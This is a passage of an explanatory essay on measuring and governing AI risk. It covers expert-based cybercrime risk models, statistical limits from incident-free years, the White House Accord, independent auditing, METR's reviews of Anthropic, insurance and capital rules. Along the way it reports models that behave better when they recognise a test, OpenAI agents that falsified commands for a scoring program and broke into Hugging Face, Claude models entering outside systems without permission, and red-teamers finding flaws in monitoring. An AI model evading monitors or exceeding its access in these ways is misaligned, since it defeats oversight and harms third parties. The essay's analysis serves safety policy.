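Murray and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, tried to put numbers on the risk of cybercrime. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. One is ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

The model has four inputs: how many groups attempt such attacks, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. The team first used police, government and industry data to estimate these inputs for a world without useful AI. Cybersecurity experts then estimated how each input would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

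Invented figures show how the inputs combine. Suppose an attack has three steps with a 50, 40 and 50 per cent chance of success, which multiply to 10 per cent. AI raises the first two to 60 and 50 per cent, so the overall chance becomes 15 per cent:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
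| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Average yearly damage | $100 million | $337.5 million |

The damage more than triples, although no input rises by more than half. Murray and colleagues likewise found that no single input accounted for most of the increase. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if the experts overestimate all four by half, the total is about five times too high.

Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were in that range. A computer repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, and calculated the damage. Banks simulate yearly losses in a similar way, but they use loss records instead of experts' guesses.

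The work is slow. For this one scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others, and make them again. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. One seems to have ignored the starting figure, because their estimate with AI was only a third of it. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was.

To save time, the team also asked a language model to simulate the experts. On average, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which set of estimates was closer to the truth.

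The AI available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI, so it can't measure how much a developer's safeguards help. It also relies on tests of technical hacking, although many attacks begin by deceiving an employee.

Publishing the numbers is still useful because critics can point to the input that looks wrong. Ransomware attacks on small businesses are also common enough that researchers can compare the estimates with what happens. That is much harder for an attack on a large power plant, another of the nine scenarios.

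The result is an estimate of average yearly damage, which a bank would call expected loss. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about that average, but gives little information about how much worse than average a bad year could be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, calls for estimating the probability that a system causes more than a set amount of harm within a set time, which is closer to the banks' percentile. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes rough numerical scores as an alternative when precise numbers are not feasible.

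### What thirty years without a catastrophe can show

A simpler approach is to count the years in which nothing terrible has happened. Suppose six developers have each worked for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 company-years. If the true chance were 10 per cent a year for each company, the probability of getting through all 30 would be 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4 per cent. The usual standard in statistics is to rule out anything with a probability below 5 per cent, so a yearly chance of 10 per cent is just excluded. Smaller chances are not:

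| True yearly chance per company | Probability of 30 company-years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The exact limit is about 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of company-years gives an approximation of 10 per cent. This limit offers very little reassurance, because a yearly chance of 9 per cent per company would fall below it, and with six companies that would mean a 43 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe each year.

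Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent, the figure bank supervisors chose, would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 500 years for six developers. Banks struggled to estimate their one-in-a-thousand-year losses even though they had thousands of smaller losses to extrapolate from.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a leading model in May 2024, solved 12.5 per cent of the problems in a standard hacking test that month, and that the best result had passed 50 per cent by October 2025. Safe years with models that could barely hack are therefore little evidence about the risk from more capable ones. Counting only the latest year leaves six company-years, one for each of the six developers, and raises the limit to 39 per cent.

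### When a model may recognize the test

Developers can run tests much faster than they can accumulate years of operation. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the same arithmetic puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at about 0.1 per cent per trial. The trials provide far more evidence than 30 company-years can, but that limit would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

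The limit applies only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluators have seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass all 3,000 trials and still misbehave often in ordinary work. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

The Hugging Face case shows how this can happen without any plan to mislead people. The agents changed their behaviour according to what they expected the scoring program to check. They worked on falsifying their commands but did not seem to try to hide their reasoning, and one agent's notes suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. If they had expected someone to read their reasoning, the logs might have been less revealing.

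Bank examiners faced a similar problem at Daiwa, but they could check managers' claims against payroll and trading records from ordinary days. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with monitoring data from ordinary use, and developers hold most of that data.

### Near misses and expert judgement

People can make sensible decisions without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. International aviation rules require investigators to study near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame, and Basel II treated near misses as an input to risk management, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. The Hugging Face break-in harmed the company, but it was a near miss rather than a catastrophe. OpenAI could learn from it to remove the impossible tasks, separate the agents properly and watch for messages between them, without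 estimating any probability.

A good count of near misses could also improve estimates of AI risk. Suppose developers record 20 serious escapes from test environments in a year, and experts think one in 1,000 such escapes would end in catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent if the true figure is one in 10,000. Nobody knows which is right, but if better controls cut the escapes to five, the chance falls by three-quarters in either case. A board could track that improvement without agreeing on the level of risk.

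This works only if developers record escapes consistently. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording AI near misses, and the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes them. The OECD counts them as hazards, but in the same category as speeches and forecasts. Automatic monitoring would not be enough, because people reported 38 per cent of the incidents in a study of AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Better recording could also make a careful developer look more dangerous, as it can with banks.

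Expert judgement can be useful in a similar way. Suppose experts disagree about whether AI-assisted ransomware will cause $100 million or $1 billion of damage a year, but agree that a certain safeguard would prevent a tenth of it. The safeguard would then save between $10 million and $100 million a year, so if it costs $5 million, it is worth buying whichever estimate is right. The developer might still refuse to pay, since the savings go to the victims.

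Disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe does matter when deciding whether to release a model at all. If the worst outcome is a million deaths, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths at a probability of one in 1,000, but ten at one in 100,000. Near misses and safeguards can lower either estimate, but they can't show which one a developer should start from. For now, the company that wants to release the model usually makes that choice.

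## 2025 to December 2026: auditors, boards and insurers take up AI risk

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed that people other than those who build a model should check how well the company controls it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers, which roughly match the way banks divide risk work. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

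| Layer of the accord | Nearest equivalent in a bank | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and in use | Business units, the first line of defence | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | The risk department and internal audit, the second and third lines | The team in place by 31 December 2026 |
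| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The external auditor and, in part, the supervisor | The auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | The board's risk or audit committee | A meeting, if possible, by 31 January 2027 |

The controls have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and companies should make sure their models do not break into other systems. Three signatories had recently had such incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

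Banks keep the risk department separate from internal audit, while the accord assigns both functions to a single internal team. In September the team's job was to check the controls, but the December list describes a team that will "monitor model safety". Monitoring is itself a control, so a team that does both will be auditing its own work.

The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. Each company writes its own standards, so one developer could meet a strict standard and another a lax one, and both could announce that they had passed their audits. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, they report to the board committee, and the December list does not mention publishing anything.

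No regulator can enforce the accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no enforcement mechanism. In October the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did not name a penalty. California's law does penalize developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million.

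The board committee may be the most useful layer. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before the Hugging Face break-in. At National Australia Bank, auditors' warnings about the currency options desk did not reach the board. Such warnings are harder to ignore or keep from the board when a committee hears directly from the internal team and the external auditor, provided its members understand what they hear and can delay a release.

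### What an auditor could sign

Suppose a developer uses software to monitor its AI agents and stop any that try to leave their test environment. An auditor could attest that the software exists, that it works, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Checking that monitoring software is in place is ordinary audit work. The auditor reads the settings, confirms that the software runs on every system it should cover, and finds out who receives alerts overnight. Accountants already offer something similar in SOC 2 reports on companies' information security. A type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a type 2 report covers whether they operated properly over a period, usually several months.

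The auditor has to try to beat the software to find out whether it works against a capable AI agent. According to METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Checking only that the two companies had monitoring would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

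If the software stops all 300 escapes that an auditor stages, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, but that estimate covers only the kinds of escape the auditor thought of. The result also goes out of date when the company trains a new model or changes the software. Accountants avoid this problem when they audit a past year's accounts, because the transactions no longer change. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

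An auditor would need an estimate of the harm and a limit to compare it with to attest that the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither exists in an agreed form. Financial auditors mostly avoid this kind of judgement. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, not on whether the company is a safe investment. The closest they come is warning when they doubt that it can stay in business for another year.

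METR has come closer than anyone to an opinion on risk. METR (2026) reviewed a part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

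An audit certificate that recorded only whether the auditor agreed would have left all this out. A director needs to know both whether the auditor accepts the claim and whether the company had good grounds for making it, because a company that was right by luck may be wrong later.

### Rules for the auditors

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, wants rules for auditors. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Reports should also state what the auditor did not examine, since customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

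The audit firm A-LIGN made a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. By early November, the accounting firm EY was advising directors on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). These firms would gain from rules that require accredited assessors, since they already have the accreditation, just as consultants gained when banks took up operational risk. Their complaint is still correct, because without a shared rule the cheapest way to keep the promise is to hire a lenient auditor and show it little.

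In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that no AI company own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on the findings. They also ask that evaluators control what they publish, and that companies use several evaluators and let them reveal where they disagree. A rule requiring several evaluators would have been useful at Barings, where the one outside accounting firm in Singapore judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory.

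AVERI, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed grading the audits. The lowest grade would be a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest would be continuous verification designed to work even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. Readers could then distinguish audits that might otherwise share a name. Someone else would have to write a separate standard for how safe a company has to be.

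Accountants know how to document evidence, sample records and handle conflicts of interest, while technical evaluators know how a model might cheat. Desai concedes that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, have announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests.

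There are also proposals for who should oversee the work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested one like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's power to fine or expel members is effective because the law requires most brokers to belong and a government agency supervises FINRA. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, went further in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release, in addition to company tests and independent assessment, and that the law make this compulsory. Such tests would fall most heavily on the companies with the most advanced models, including Microsoft's rivals.

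The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company sued over a disaster could present a favourable audit as evidence that it had been careful, even if the auditor had examined very little.

### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Accountants had a similar argument about independence a generation ago. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and about $27 million for other work, and could have lost both by upsetting Enron's managers. The accountants' own association then wrote the auditing standards, and accounting firms reviewed one another.

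The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards and to inspect and punish audit firms. The act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. Chief executives had to certify the accounts personally. Managers had to assess their financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor had to give an opinion on them too. Most companies used the COSO framework for this, which had given the term "operations risk" an early official use in 1991.

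| | Financial audits before 2002 | Financial audits after 2002 | AI audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for listed companies | Yes, for listed companies | No |
| Standard for the company | Shared accounting rules | Shared accounting rules | Each company's own |
| Who writes the auditing standards? | The profession | A public board | Nobody yet |
| Who inspects the auditors? | Other audit firms | A public board | Nobody yet |
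| Who hires the auditor? | Often managers, in practice | Independent directors | The company |
| Consulting for the same client | Mostly allowed | Largely banned | No rule |

AI audits are less developed than financial audits were when Enron failed in 2001. Investors could then at least compare two companies' profits under the same accounting rules and sue an auditor who had signed false accounts. Those rules had taken decades to build, and AI developers are trying to do without comparable ones.

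The act still lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, although independent directors make the choice. Several large banks failed in 2008 after receiving clean audits, partly because an audit of the accounts does not assess whether the bank is taking sensible risks. Better independence rules make an auditor more likely to report what it finds, but they do not widen the scope of the audit.

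### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix a dangerous model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

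They saw far more than an ordinary auditor might expect, including test scores for unreleased models and data on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not ask to try those models themselves and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

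*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"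 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Neither version was false. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the public sentence placed the company below its threshold without showing how close it was. Banks could likewise choose the more favourable result when two curves fitted their losses equally well. A company that measures itself against its own threshold will usually have a defensible reason to come out below it, and outsiders can notice this only by reading the calculations.

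Most of that working is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the gaps were, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

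That reason is serious, because a report that speeds up everyone's research would increase the danger it was meant to measure. It is also convenient, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the cuts it justifies. Bank supervisors face a similar problem and publish little of what they read in a bank's files, but they can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would put the evidence before people with legal powers without publishing it for competitors.

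The terms of METR's reviews have varied. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing. They had worked only from the company's report, and expected better terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on evaluators. An investor comparing these reviews would need to read the terms as closely as the findings.

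METR does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews, so it avoids the problem that ruined Arthur Andersen. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But AI companies still give it access and free use of their models, as METR discloses, and any of them can stop inviting it. Holding several developers' secrets also makes an evaluator an attractive target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

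### What Anthropic's securities filing tells investors

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to warn investors about anything likely to hurt them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also describes a route to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Duball adds that the company warns of possible "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says that agents acting on their own could make errors and security failures more harmful.

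In early November Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published its assessment the same week. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filings do not show whether METR's work prompted the change. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had said in a voluntary report that it had not yet met the threshold. Investors can sue over the amended filing if it is misleading.

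Unlike the accord, securities law carries a penalty, because investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them and they lose money. It gives people no claim for harm done by a model. Companies protect themselves from investors' lawsuits by warning of as much as possible, so a frightening list of risks is partly a legal precaution. The warning about humanity gives no probability, and an investor cannot use it to judge whether Anthropic is more dangerous than a competitor with milder warnings.

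OpenAI put off its own share sale. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

### Insurers and courts

Insurers could put a price on AI risk without any new law by charging careless developers more. Many have so far avoided the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. With an exclusion, the customer gets no information about the size of the risk and no discount for reducing it.

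Specialists have started to fill the gap in cover. Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to sell cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. AIUC tests a company's AI agents against its own standard and insures those that pass. This is close to what Calomiris and Herring wanted for operational risk, which was an insurer that inspects the controls because it must pay if they fail. It works for chatbots that misquote prices, because there are many chatbots and each mistake is small.

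Frontier developers need much more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of damage. An insurer whose cover is capped at $300 million pays the same whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so its premium cannot reflect the difference.

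Courts can make developers pay for harm after it has happened. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, they allege that OpenAI broke a Californian law against computer fraud and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If either case succeeds, other developers will have a better idea of what counts as too little care.

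Damages normally depend on the harm done, however, and this attack did little harm compared with what its methods might have done elsewhere. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when a developer's carelessness causes modest harm but could have caused a disaster too large for it to pay for, the court should add punitive damages for that risk. The developer would then pay for part of the risk while it still could. The court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the same scarce evidence that everyone else has.

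### A capital charge for AI developers

Bank regulators responded to operational risk by requiring banks to fund more of their business with shareholders' money. No American or European law requires AI developers to do the same for the harm their models might cause. A hypothetical example of a developer shows what such a rule could achieve.

The company has assets of $30 billion, loans of $10 billion and $20 billion of capital. A regulator makes its shareholders put in another $5 billion, and the company keeps the money as cash. In a bad year for business, its data centres and other assets lose $22 billion of their value. In a disaster, its model causes $100 billion of damage, a court holds it liable for everything, and victims and lenders share what it owns in proportion to what they are owed:

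| | Without the extra capital | With the extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' loss in the bad year | $2 billion | None |
| Victims' compensation after the disaster | $27 billion | $32 billion |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | $73 billion | $68 billion |

The buffer protects the lenders as intended in the bad year. After the disaster, it pays for about a twentieth of the damage, and the victims would get less than the table shows if the lenders had a prior claim on the data centres. If the harm is deaths rather than broken equipment, even full compensation would not undo it.

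The example assumes that investors don't expect the company to recover. If they did, it could raise more money. BP survived paying roughly $65 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill because it had other oil fields to sell or profit from. An AI developer's main asset, however, might be the model that caused the disaster, and a government could order the developer to switch it off.

Capital rules are also an odd tool for companies funded the way AI developers are. The bank in the 1988 example owed £92 of every £100 to depositors, so an 8 per cent minimum constrained it. The hypothetical developer already has capital worth two-thirds of its assets. Real developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its shareholders would already lose far more in a disaster than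 any plausible capital rule would add, so having too little at stake is not why they accept the risk.

Compulsory insurance could raise more, because the companies would pay for one another's disasters. US nuclear power stations have been insured this way since the 1970s. Each operator buys about $500 million of private cover for its site, and if an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, bringing the total cover to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the least careful ones. Six AI developers that each promised $10 billion could cover $60 billion, but an accident that discredited the whole industry might leave all six unable to pay.

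The nuclear pool is still small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. The American pool would cover less than a tenth of that, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.
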